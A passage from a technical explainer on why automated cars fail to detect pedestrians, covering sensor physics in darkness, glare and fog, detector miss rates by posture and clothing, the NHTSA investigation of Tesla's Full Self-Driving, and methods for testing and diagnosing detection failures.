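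Dark cloth can cause gaps at short range too. *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) found holes in the lidar image where people wore much darker clothes, even close to the robot. In one case, the lidar picked up only a reflective vest. In an older bench test, *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017), most colours returned similar amounts of light, but black returned a very different amount. The measured distance to the black target, about 2.4 metres away, was still within 23 millimetres of the distance to the others. So the main danger is that dark cloth returns no reading, since the readings it does return are accurate. Visible colour is only a rough guide to what lidar will detect, because lidar uses infrared light, which some black-looking fabrics reflect well.

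Retroreflective cloth, by contrast, returns so much light that the signal spills into neighbouring pixels. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) reported this effect even when the reflector filled only one pixel. Larger reflectors caused more widespread glare, and their colour (yellow, red, orange or white) made almost no difference.

Lidar may also fail to measure the distance to the material that reflects its light most strongly. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard robot whose lidar showed the reflective strips on safety vests very clearly by brightness, but often gave no distance for them. The software used the distances of the surrounding points instead. This works when the fabric around the strips is bright, but may fail when it is too dark to return a reading.

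Someone in black clothing with reflective strips could therefore be hard for both the camera and the lidar to detect. The camera may record only bright bars. The lidar may return only the strips, or it may register them without measuring their distance and leave holes in the data around them. None of these studies measured both sensors on the same person, but their results give a physical reason to expect that both will sometimes miss the same person at the same time. Radar is less likely to share this weakness, because its waves pass through most clothing and reflect from the body.

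### People whom detectors miss more often

Posture, as well as clothing, affects miss rates. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight camera detectors on 34,720 street images from 31 European cities. The images contained 194,909 pedestrians at least 60 pixels tall. The researchers used labels for the position and visibility of 17 points on each body to sort people by posture, then compared miss rates. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average.

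| Missed more often | Missed less often | Average gap in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and close together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Both arms fairly straight | An elbow bent by 90° or more | 4.9 |
| Side-on to the car | Facing the car | 3.0 |
| Side-on to the car | Facing away | 6.3 |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| Wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
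| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same feature visible | 4.7 |

The side-on gap matters especially because people crossing the road are usually side-on to approaching cars. A person standing at the kerb with their legs together is also harder to detect than one already walking. The posture gaps remained when the researchers repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall in the images, so small, distant figures do not fully explain them.

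These results also suggest that rarity does not fully explain the misses. The detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, even though straight arms were three times as common in the images. They detected people facing away most reliably, although this was the smallest of the three groups by direction. The proportions in the training images may have differed from those in the test images, but some outlines still seem harder for a detector to separate from the background, however many examples it has. The result for bent elbows also suggests that carrying something does not always make a person harder to detect. A phone or shopping bag leaves the outline mostly intact, while an umbrella can cover the head and shoulders.

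The scoring method may have inflated the largest gap. A detection counted only if the detector's box and the labelled box overlapped by at least half of the area they covered together. If the label covers a man's whole body but the detector boxes only the half visible above a parked car, he may count as a miss even though the detector found him.

Better detectors had smaller gaps. The best, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6% of pedestrians at this threshold, and its miss rate was 2.5 percentage points higher for people seen side-on than for people facing away. The worst, MGAN, missed 41.9%, with a gap of 9.2 points. Extra training on pedestrian images helped a general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-S, with hidden left ankles, reducing the associated increase in miss rate from 32.7 to 20.9 points, but it widened the side-on gap from 3.7 to 7.9 points. All eight detectors worked on single images, without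 lidar or tracking.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Brandao, which found that the detectors of the time missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. One likely reason is that children look smaller in the image. Official tests only partly cover this risk. In the rating test described in IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, the child dummy runs out in daylight, and the tests in the dark use only adult dummies.

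The evidence on skin tone is harder to interpret. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern reported in 2019 that precision was 2.8% lower for people with darker skin in low light. Precision depends on false alarms, so this figure is not a miss rate. In 2025, Li and colleagues studied age, sex and skin tone and found stronger biases at night. They also found a miss rate 1.19% higher for women than for men. They labelled fewer than 5,000 pedestrians by hand in each dataset, which limits how precisely they could measure small differences. A developer should measure these gaps on its own system, by day and at night, without assuming that the 2019 figures still hold or that newer networks have removed the biases.

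Neither the track tests nor the study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues gives a separate result for wheelchair users, and the posture findings do not show whether they are easier or harder to detect. Detectors found people with bent knees more easily, but did much worse when something hid the hips, knees or ankles, as a wheelchair's wheels and armrests may do. The scooter result does not settle the matter, because scooter riders stand.

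An ordinary test set would probably include too few wheelchair users to show how often a detector misses them. If one pedestrian in 500 used a wheelchair, a set of 5,000 pedestrians would contain about ten wheelchair users. A detector that missed one wheelchair user in ten would still have a 35% chance of detecting all ten. Developers have to seek out enough wheelchair users, and enough people with walking frames, crutches and pushchairs, to measure each group's miss rate separately.

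## Why darkness, glare, fog and rain cause misses

A detector that easily finds a pedestrian at noon may miss the same person at night or in fog because the sensors record too little of that person. Each condition affects some sensors more than others, so a car can sometimes rely on the ones that still work well. When it can't, it has to detect that its sensing has got worse and slow down.

### What each condition does to each sensor

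| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Noisy image, little detail beyond the headlights | Almost no effect | No effect |
| Low sun | White patches and haze | Some extra noise | No effect |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Weak returns, false points | Very little effect |
| Rain | Drops blur the lens or windscreen | Weaker returns, false points | Little effect unless very heavy |

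In the dark, random noise can hide a pedestrian from a camera. Each pixel counts the photons (particles of light) that reach it during an exposure, and the count varies by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 25 varies by about 5, or 20%. If a man's coat is 10% brighter than the hedge behind him, the difference is clear at 10,000 photons but smaller than the noise at 25. Software can average neighbouring pixels to reduce the noise, but this also removes detail.

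A pedestrian 60 metres from the headlights gets only a quarter as much light as one at 30 metres. Low beams also point downwards to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, so they may light little more than the pedestrian's legs. A longer camera exposure collects more light but blurs the image, because a car at 72 km/h travels 67 centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second.

Glare gives a camera too much light. Each pixel can hold only so much, and once full it records pure white whatever is in front of it. Low sun fills a patch of pixels. Some of its light also scatters inside the lens and windscreen, especially if they are dirty, and spreads a pale haze over the rest of the image. A shorter exposure keeps the bright pixels from filling but leaves the shadows too dark. Many car cameras therefore combine short and long exposures, but this fails where the sun fills pixels even in the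 shortest one.

Fog droplets scatter light from the pedestrian away from the camera and scatter other light towards it, so the person fades into the background:

contrast at distance d = original contrast × e^(−βd)

Here β measures how thick the fog is. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. If visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 30 metres away keeps 41% of their contrast. At 65 metres, the detection distance in the sample requirement above, they keep 14%.

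Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but its pulses have to cross the fog twice. In the same fog, only 2% of the light gets through on the round trip to a pedestrian 65 metres away, in addition to the usual loss with distance. A lidar that measures every 0.1° horizontally and every 0.2° vertically would place about 30 points on an adult at that distance in clear air. If fog removes four-fifths of them, the software has about six points to recognise a person from.

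Droplets near the car also reflect the pulses, so the lidar reports points where nothing solid exists. Raindrops can set off false obstacle warnings unless software filters out their reflections, as *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) notes in a discussion of lidar in bad weather. But a filter strict enough to remove every raindrop's reflection may also delete the few points from a distant pedestrian.

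Fog affects radar much less because radar waves are far longer than a fog droplet is wide. The droplets have radii of 0.01 to 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Lidar light has a wavelength of about one micron, so the droplets scatter it strongly, whereas car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites studies that found only negligible effects on radar in fog and rain. Its own experiments rely on this assumption without testing it, because they add simulated weather only to the camera and lidar data.

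Those long waves also make radar's picture coarse. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a 10-centimetre antenna gives a beam of about 2.2°. At 65 metres that beam is 2.5 metres wide, and a person standing beside a parked car can merge with the car in the radar's picture.

Radar separates objects well when they move at different speeds, but a person standing still has the same speed as the road, the signs and the parked cars. Many older systems ignored reflections from stationary objects so that the car wouldn't brake for drain covers and bridges. Someone walking straight across the road is also hard to detect because they barely move towards or away from the car, although their swinging arms and legs give a faint signal. Newer imaging radars reduce these problems by measuring height and finer angles.

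### When sensors disagree

Sensor fusion can detect a pedestrian whom one sensor has almost missed, but it can also discard one whom another sensor has correctly detected. Suppose a camera misses 10% of pedestrians and a radar misses 20%, and that their misses are independent. A system that reports anyone detected by either sensor misses only 2%, but it also reports the false alarms of both. A system that reports only people detected by both has few false alarms but misses 28%. If glare then raises the camera's miss rate to 60%, the first system misses 12% and the second misses 68%, compared with 20% for the radar alone.

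Most systems weigh the evidence instead of applying such simple rules. Suppose that in thin fog the camera software estimates a 30% chance that a shape is a person. The radar picks up a return from the same place, and such a return is five times as likely when a person is there as when nobody is. Multiplying the odds by five raises the chance to 68%, which passes a 50% threshold. In blinding glare, the camera software may estimate a chance of only 2%, because nothing in the white patch looks like a person. The same radar return raises that to only 9%, so the system discards the detection.

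In the second case, the system wrongly counted a low score from a blinded camera as evidence that nobody was there. That score is almost no evidence either way, so the system should have relied on the radar. A network that fuses the raw data has to learn from examples when to do this, and if nearly all of its examples come from clear days, it may learn that the camera is usually right.

According to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026), some methods estimate each sensor's uncertainty and adjust how they combine the sensors' data to match, but they often give limited protection once bad weather has badly corrupted the shapes in the lidar data. Fog weakens cameras and lidar at the same time, so a car that has both may still need radar. Researchers know little about how conflicting sensor data affects the car's later decisions, according to *ObsDriveBench*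 (2026), a test of how well AI models understand driving scenes in bad weather.

### Night-time crashes and track tests

The clearest field evidence on darkness comes from automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports on a study by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, which covered nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Cars with pedestrian emergency braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than the same models without it, and 30% fewer crashes that caused injury.

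Cicchino also had lighting details for nearly 650 of the crashes. The braking systems cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night, but made no difference on unlit roads at night. This matters because three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen at night.

Speed, as well as darkness, may explain why the systems made no difference on unlit roads. Those roads tend to be fast, and the systems also made no difference on roads with limits of 50 mph or more. Only some of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, which could have been too few to reveal a small benefit.

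Track tests can separate the effect of darkness from that of speed. IIHS ran eight small SUVs through its standard pedestrian tests in full darkness. The Volkswagen Taos, which used only radar, did about as well as in daylight, but its daylight result was the worst of the eight. The other seven generally did worse in the dark, more so on low beams than high beams. The two best at night, the Toyota C-HR and Ford Bronco Sport, combined a camera with radar, but the other three cars with both sensors did no better than the two with only cameras. Good headlights did not guarantee a good result either, since the C-HR beat every other car on low beams even with poor headlights.

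Newer cars still differ widely in how well they detect pedestrians at night. In the 2025 clothing trials, the Subaru Forester succeeded and the Honda CR-V failed. A driverless car with lidar should depend much less on street lighting, but none of these tests included one, so its developer has to measure its night-time miss rate.

### How a car can detect that its sensing is degraded

A car can check its cameras by looking for low contrast, blur or large white patches in the image, or by using a network trained on pictures of fog, glare and dirty lenses. It can also compare what it detects with its map. If the map shows a road sign 80 metres ahead and the camera software doesn't detect it until the car is 40 metres away, the camera's range for signs has fallen to about 40 metres. The range for pedestrians is probably shorter still, because a sign is brighter and has a simpler shape. If the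 car has radar, a vehicle that the radar tracks but the cameras miss also suggests a problem with the cameras.

The car can then use the stopping-distance formula to choose a speed. If fog cuts its detection range to 20 metres on a wet road with moderate grip, it should drive no faster than about 38 km/h, and slower still to leave a safety margin. Slowing to 38 km/h from 72 km/h takes 71 metres if the car brakes gently, at 2 m/s². The car therefore has to recognise a fog bank well before entering it, or brake hard and risk being hit from behind. Stopping completely carries the same risk, especially on a fast road in fog, unless the car can first get out of the traffic.

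A car's check for poor visibility can fail because it depends on the sensor it is checking. In a camera image, thick fog is a smooth grey area, much like an empty road under a dull sky. If glare covers only a small patch, a measurement averaged over the whole image may look normal, even though a pedestrian may be in that patch. Like a pedestrian detector, the check has a threshold that trades missed cases against false alarms. A sensitive setting makes the car slow down for harmless haze, so a developer who wants a smoother ride has a reason to make the check less sensitive.

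### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA is investigating whether this kind of check works in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras.

The only person killed in the crashes under investigation was a pedestrian, Johna Story, aged 71. In November 2023 she got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun. A Tesla Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case has since settled on undisclosed terms, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

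NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in October 2024, after the company reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to CBS News' *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system faces probe after pedestrian death*. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, which caused one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

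The suspected defect is that FSD fails to detect when its cameras are impaired and fails to warn the driver properly. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed similar crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Because these detection failures involved vehicles, the investigation is stronger evidence about whether FSD detects poor visibility than about whether it misses pedestrians.

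Tesla began work on an update to the check on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests that it would not have affected the other six. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes that some may have gone unreported, so nine is a minimum count.

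Tesla said in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA cites this statement in the document that closed the preliminary stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), but did not know when Tesla had installed the capability or in which cars. If the term means that the network receives raw pixel readings, the network could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards. It could not recover detail from a saturated pixel, and the raw readings would help little in fog. Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had also changed the cameras on older cars.

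NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests to Tesla. One is for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA also asked how far away FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and hand over control. Other requests cover whether updates meant to reduce false alarms had increased missed detections, and why Tesla had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

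The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear for itself. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside that definition, because a car has wipers and headlights. A finding in Tesla's favour would therefore not show that FSD reliably detects pedestrians at night.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us" (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding since then.

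### Cameras alone or several types of sensor

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that cameras had become so good that ordinary radar made the combined system worse. This is plausible because radar has low resolution and produces false returns. If the software can't determine which sensor is correct, a second sensor can cause needless braking or make the system discard a correct detection.

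Some test results also support using cameras alone. In the IIHS night tests, the two camera-only SUVs matched three that also had radar. The Forester that did well in the 2025 trials used only cameras, while the CR-V that failed used both cameras and radar. A good camera system can therefore beat a poor system that combines the two, but these results don't establish whether radar would have improved the Forester further, because the cars also differed in their cameras, software and braking rules.

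The main argument for more sensors is that darkness and glare do not affect radar, and fog hardly does, so it can still provide information when a camera provides almost none. Musk conceded part of this, writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", though he said no such radar existed at the time. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, replies that high-resolution imaging radar is now widely available. It also infers from the title of a document, "Radar Saves Us", that Tesla knew radar would detect what its cameras missed, but this is a guess because Electrek has not seen the document.

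Story's death does not settle the argument either. Radar would have worked normally in the glare, but an older radar might have ignored a person standing among stationary cars or merged her with one of them. A modern imaging radar or a lidar would have been more likely to distinguish her from the cars.

These sensor limits matter more when nobody is supervising the car, because a driver who gets a late warning may still brake. If a driverless car has only cameras and they are blinded, it has no other way to detect a pedestrian, so its safety depends on recognising the problem in time. A camera-only fleet could stay off the road in fog, but low sun can blind a camera on any clear day, as soon as the car turns a corner. Its developer has to show that the cars slow down before glare hides someone. A developer that uses several types of sensor has to show that its fusion software still reports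 a pedestrian when only one sensor detects the person.

Developers could test directly whether radar helps by training the same software with and without it, running both versions on the same recorded scenes in darkness, glare and fog, and comparing their missed pedestrians and false alarms. Tesla is well placed to do this because it has built cars both with and without radar.

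## Searching for failures before the public meets them

A developer can look for missed pedestrians in recorded driving, in simulation and on a test track. Nobody can list every driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, so the search has to concentrate on conditions likely to cause misses.

### From hazards to slices

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its cars miss road workers at night. The search has five steps.

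1. List the hazardous conditions. Crash reports, sensor physics and earlier tests all suggest some. The Insurance Institute's track trials, for example, are a reason to list reflective strips on dark clothing.
2. Turn each condition into a slice, using a rule that software can apply. "Night" might mean an average image brightness below a set value, and "road worker" might mean anyone within 50 metres of mapped roadworks.
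3. Gather cases for each slice from recordings, then stage or simulate the ones that are missing.
4. Run the system and count the people, misses and false alarms in each slice.
5. Report the number of people beside each miss rate, and say which slices are too small to judge, as a slice of ten wheelchair users would be.

The third step can go wrong if engineers use the detector's own output to choose the cases, because they will leave out the people it never detects. Working backwards is safer. If the lidar tracks a worker 20 metres ahead, the worker was probably already there when the car was 65 metres away, so engineers can check what the camera software reported then.

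It is hard to know when to stop testing. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing specialists at nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat*. None reported an established method for deciding when the tested scenarios provide enough coverage.

### Recordings, simulation and track tests

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | Misses involving real clothes, light and behaviour | Rare conditions, and the effects of a different driving decision |
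| Simulation | Rare or dangerous combinations, over thousands of repeatable runs | Failures caused by materials or sensor effects that the simulator gets wrong |
| Track tests | Failures of the whole car, with real sensors and brakes | Anything that needs many runs, natural movement or a busy street |

A recording does not change in response to the software, so if a new version would have braked earlier, the later images still show the view from a car that did not. Recordings are therefore better for testing detection than for testing whether the car would have stopped.

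A simulation can respond to the car's actions, but its results may be wrong in two ways. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They call it false confidence when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm when it fails only in simulation. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence is more dangerous because developers may deploy a car that misses pedestrians.

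### Selecting the riskiest images

In August 2026, Fabian Hüger of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, published a trial of this kind of search, *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*. The trial started with 1,000 images from a car's front camera. A language model suggested hazardous conditions, and Hüger reduced the list to six slices that simple software could recognise. Each slice received a higher weight if a miss would be severe, the condition was common, detection was difficult, or people were likely to trust the system too much.

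An image's risk score was the sum of the weights of its slices. Hüger compared the 200 highest-scoring images with 200 chosen at random.

| Slice | Weight | Share of all 1,000 images | Share of 200 random images | Share of 200 risk-selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person close to a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant person | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
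| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

The detector had a "critical failure" in 98.5% of the risk-selected images and 34.0% of the random ones. Most of this threefold difference follows from the definition of a critical failure, which required both that the detector miss someone in the image and that the image belong to at least one slice. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice, so they could not count as critical failures however many people the detector missed.

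All 200 risk-selected images could count as misses. A random 200 would include only about 73 that could, so the expected miss rate could not exceed about 37%. The detector missed someone in 68 of the 200 random images (34.0%), or roughly 93% of those that could count. The fair comparison is therefore about 93% for random images against 98.5% for risk-selected ones.

The detector also missed a larger share of labelled pedestrians in the random images (95.5%) than in the risk-selected ones (87.3%), partly because of how the risk-selected images were chosen. Software used the same detector's output to assign the slices for crowds, small people and people near vehicles. An image in which the detector found nobody usually scored zero, so the selection tended to leave out the detector's complete failures.

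Risk selection may still have helped. The risk-selected images contained at least 1,912 missed pedestrians, compared with 1,792 in another 200 images that Hüger chose with a simple hand-written rule. But the detector was the smallest version of a standard design, and it used images shrunk to 640 pixels, which probably left many distant people too small to recognise. A detector that misses more than nine people in ten will fail on almost any busy street, so the experiment cannot show whether risk selection would find the rare misses of a good detector.

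It also reveals almost nothing about darkness or glare, because only two of the 1,000 images were dark and three had glare. The selection included both of the dark images but none of those with glare, probably because glare alone scored less than one small pedestrian. Hüger acknowledges these gaps and recommends reporting results with a warning about any slice that has too little data. Hüger also suggests setting a quota for each slice and adding a random sample, so that common conditions don't crowd out rare ones.

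### Changing one condition at a time

A simulator can supply the cases that recordings lack. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested a camera detector connected to a simple braking controller in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Their search program generated scenarios and favoured those that led to collisions, late braking or needless braking.

The first 25 simulator runs kept the weather fixed and varied the pedestrian, clothing, direction and location. The detector was unreliable for both adults and children. Later runs changed selected conditions and held the others constant, which makes it easier to identify a cause. *Fail2Drive* (2026), another set of simulator tests, applies the same principle by pairing each altered route with an unaltered one in the same place and traffic.

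Bennaceur and colleagues ran each combination of distance, direction and pedestrian type 15 times. Pedestrian size had the clearest effect. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, while its results for adults were fairly stable. It also failed on an adult at short range. The researchers suspected a cluttered background, but they did not vary the clutter to check.

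They also ran 15 tests for each clothing condition. The detector usually found adults, but the car braked late in at least one case with bright clothing. A single case could be due to chance, so it is a reason to run more tests but doesn't prove that bright clothes cause misses.

With the simulator set to 50% fog, the detector consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late. It also missed children in clear weather, so the misses in fog do not show how much the fog worsened detection. The delays for adults are better evidence of an effect, but five runs for each type of pedestrian are too few to measure it.

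The detector's complete failure on children is much worse than the gap between children and adults in Brandao's 2019 study. This may be because the detector was trained on everyday photographs, while the children in the simulator were computer-generated. Testing it on photographs of real children would help separate the effect of the children's size from the effect of the simulator.

Bennaceur and colleagues also exclude failures outside the car's intended operating conditions, such as those in extreme fog. This keeps engineers from working on impossible cases, but it could also let a developer dismiss an inconvenient failure. A developer that excludes thick fog still has to show that the car recognises it and stops driving.

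### Automatic discovery of failing slices

Software can also search test results for groups of people whom a detector misses unusually often. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues cut each pedestrian out of the images and used CLIP, an AI model that matches pictures with descriptions, to tag features such as age, skin colour and clothing colour. A second program compared error rates for every tag and every pair of tags. Nine features with two values each give 18 tags and 144 pairs, or 162 groups in total.

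The analysis left out people who appeared very small, so that distance would not dominate the results. For one detector, the worst of the five highest-ranked slices contained 14% of the pedestrians and had an estimated miss rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. Skin colour, clothing colour and partly hidden bodies recurred in the weak slices of two of the three models tested.

However, CLIP's tags are often wrong. Hand checks of 60 samples per tag suggested that it recognised only 30% of people in bright clothing in one street dataset and 23% in another. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for such errors, but they assume that the detector is equally likely to miss a person whether CLIP tags them correctly or not. This assumption can fail in dark or blurred images, which are hard for both models.

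Searching many slices also produces false discoveries. If all 162 slices were equally easy for the detector, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about eight. Engineers should therefore confirm each suspicious slice on images they did not use in the search.

The method finds only weaknesses that involve the listed features, so it will miss a problem with umbrellas if nobody lists them. Other methods group images that a neural network represents similarly. This can reveal an unlisted problem, but people often can't tell what the images in a group have in common. On a set of face photographs, one such method put 64% of all the errors into a single group. *GH-ESD* (2025) tries to combine the strengths of both approaches. It proposes explanations, uses an AI model to find matching objects in the images, and checks the pattern statistically.

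### Whether simulated fabric and fog match the real thing

A simulator can reveal a failure only if it reproduces the cause. Retroreflective strips contain glass beads or tiny prisms that produce glare, and a simulator that renders the strips as white cloth will leave that glare out.

*The Minimal Retroreflective Microfacet Model* (Portsmouth, Raab and colleagues, 2026) reports that computer graphics researchers have paid relatively little attention to retroreflection. Nobody had compared two of the earlier models with measurements. The paper's formula closely matches measured materials, though it imitates the overall reflection without modelling the beads or prisms. Even with an accurate model of the fabric, a simulator must reproduce the camera's exposure and how bright returns spread across a lidar's pixels.

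Simulated fog is also a doubtful substitute for real fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added artificial fog to 270,000 clear-weather images, trained detectors on them, and tested the detectors on 1,140 images of real fog. The detector trained on clear images scored 0.065 on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.063 for training with one density of artificial fog and 0.059 for training with several.

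If the artificial fog had closely matched real fog, training on it should have helped. But this is indirect evidence about testing, and all the scores were very low, perhaps partly because the real images came from different places and cameras.

Artificial fog that looks more realistic to people does not necessarily produce a better detector. People preferred Mohamed and Huang's fog to an older method's in 93% of 440 comparisons. But after further training on real fog, detectors first trained on one or the other performed about equally well.

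Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulated and real runs of a small indoor car. Some failures did not carry over from one to the other, and differences in the sensor data mattered more than differences in steering and braking. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data came closest to real driving. But if this method were used to test how clothing affects detection, the pedestrian would be virtual, and the simulated clothing might not look realistic enough for the results to apply to real people.

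Real trials can also agree with a simulation too loosely to be useful. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* reports more than 10,000 simulated scenarios and a small set of trials with a real car, and difficult conditions made perception worse in both. Even if fog impairs perception in both, the simulated miss rate could still be wrong.

To check how often the simulator is wrong, a developer has to repeat simulated tests with a real car, using the same software and the same pass mark. It should repeat passes as well as failures, because repeating only the failures would never reveal tests that the software passes in simulation but fails in the real car. If the real car fails eight of 100 repeated passes, the simulator was wrong in 8% of those cases.

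### Choosing among thousands of combinations

Suppose a developer lists 12 outfits, 5 light levels, 5 kinds of weather, 8 postures and 6 distances. That makes 12 × 5 × 5 × 8 × 6 = 14,400 combinations. At 40 track runs a day, testing each one once would take 360 days.

One run per combination would also be far too few to establish a miss rate. The sample requirement above allows one miss in 10,000 for each of the 480 combinations of light, posture and clothing. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss for each combination, or 14.4 million in total.

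The usual way to reduce the number of tests is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. *TestifAI* (2026) calls such a set of tests a covering array. In this example, if all combinations are possible, 96 well-chosen tests can include every pair. Fewer would not be enough, because the 12 outfits and 8 postures alone make 96 pairs.

Tests that cover every pair of values still leave out most combinations of three, and the 96 tests include only 96 of the 480 combinations of outfit, posture and light. If a failure occurs only when someone in a particular coat crouches under a particular light, the tests have a one in five chance of including that combination. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 576 tests. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends covering pairs or groups of three for the most influential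 factors, and adding tests at the limits of each range. For this car, those would include a test with a pedestrian at exactly 65 metres.

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes choosing exact test values according to how often they occur on real roads. This method suits estimates of everyday risk, but it will rarely select a pedestrian in an unusual outfit in fog. A developer looking for failures has to test such cases more often than they occur, then allow for their true frequency when estimating overall risk.

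A developer could first run all 14,400 combinations in simulation, then divide 1,000 track runs like this:

| Track runs | Use |
|---|---|
| 96 | Cover every pair of values once |
| 500 | Test the 25 most worrying combinations 20 times each |
| 200 | Test combinations chosen at random |
| 204 | Repeat simulated passes and failures |

The combinations of conditions chosen for testing should include those where failing to detect a pedestrian would cause severe harm, where two sensors could fail together for physical reasons, or where the car barely passed in simulation. Randomly chosen tests may find problems that nobody expected. If time may run out, the tests most likely to reveal a failure should come first, as *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) advises.

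Twenty runs are enough to find a serious weakness. If the car misses a pedestrian in one run out of five, there is a 99% chance of at least one miss in 20 runs. But if it misses one in 100, there is an 82% chance of no misses in 20 runs.

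## Establishing why a pedestrian was missed

A search can reveal that a car misses road workers at night without revealing the cause. Engineers need to know the cause to choose a fix. More training images, for example, won't help if the detector found the worker and the tracker then dropped him. Engineers understand a miss when they can predict whether the car will miss a pedestrian in new cases.

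### Testing an explanation

Darkness is a condition of a miss, but it cannot be the only cause if the car detected nearly everyone else on the same street that night. If darkness alone were the cause, the car would miss people at night and detect them by day.

An explanation fitted after the event is weak, even if it is detailed. Suppose a man the car missed differed in ten ways from the people it detected, including his long coat, his umbrella and the wet road around him. Each of the 1,023 possible combinations of those differences fits the single miss equally well, so investigators need new cases to tell which one is correct.

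Predictions should cover passes as well as failures, because anyone can predict failures by choosing hard cases. Suppose an engineer stages ten encounters and names the five that the car will fail. If five fail for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause, the chance that they are exactly the five named is one in 252. The encounters should also be alike in everything except the suspected cause.

### From the logs to the cause

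Suppose a car misses a road worker who is wearing black clothes with reflective strips. The investigation has seven steps.

1. Preserve the logs. Engineers save the raw sensor data, the output of each stage, the software version and the map before anything overwrites them. A list of detected objects isn't enough, because the worker is missing from it. Poor records can also hide similar crashes, as Tesla's may have done.
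2. Replay the event with the same software. If the replay detects the worker, the cause may be something it did not reproduce, such as an overloaded computer that dropped images.
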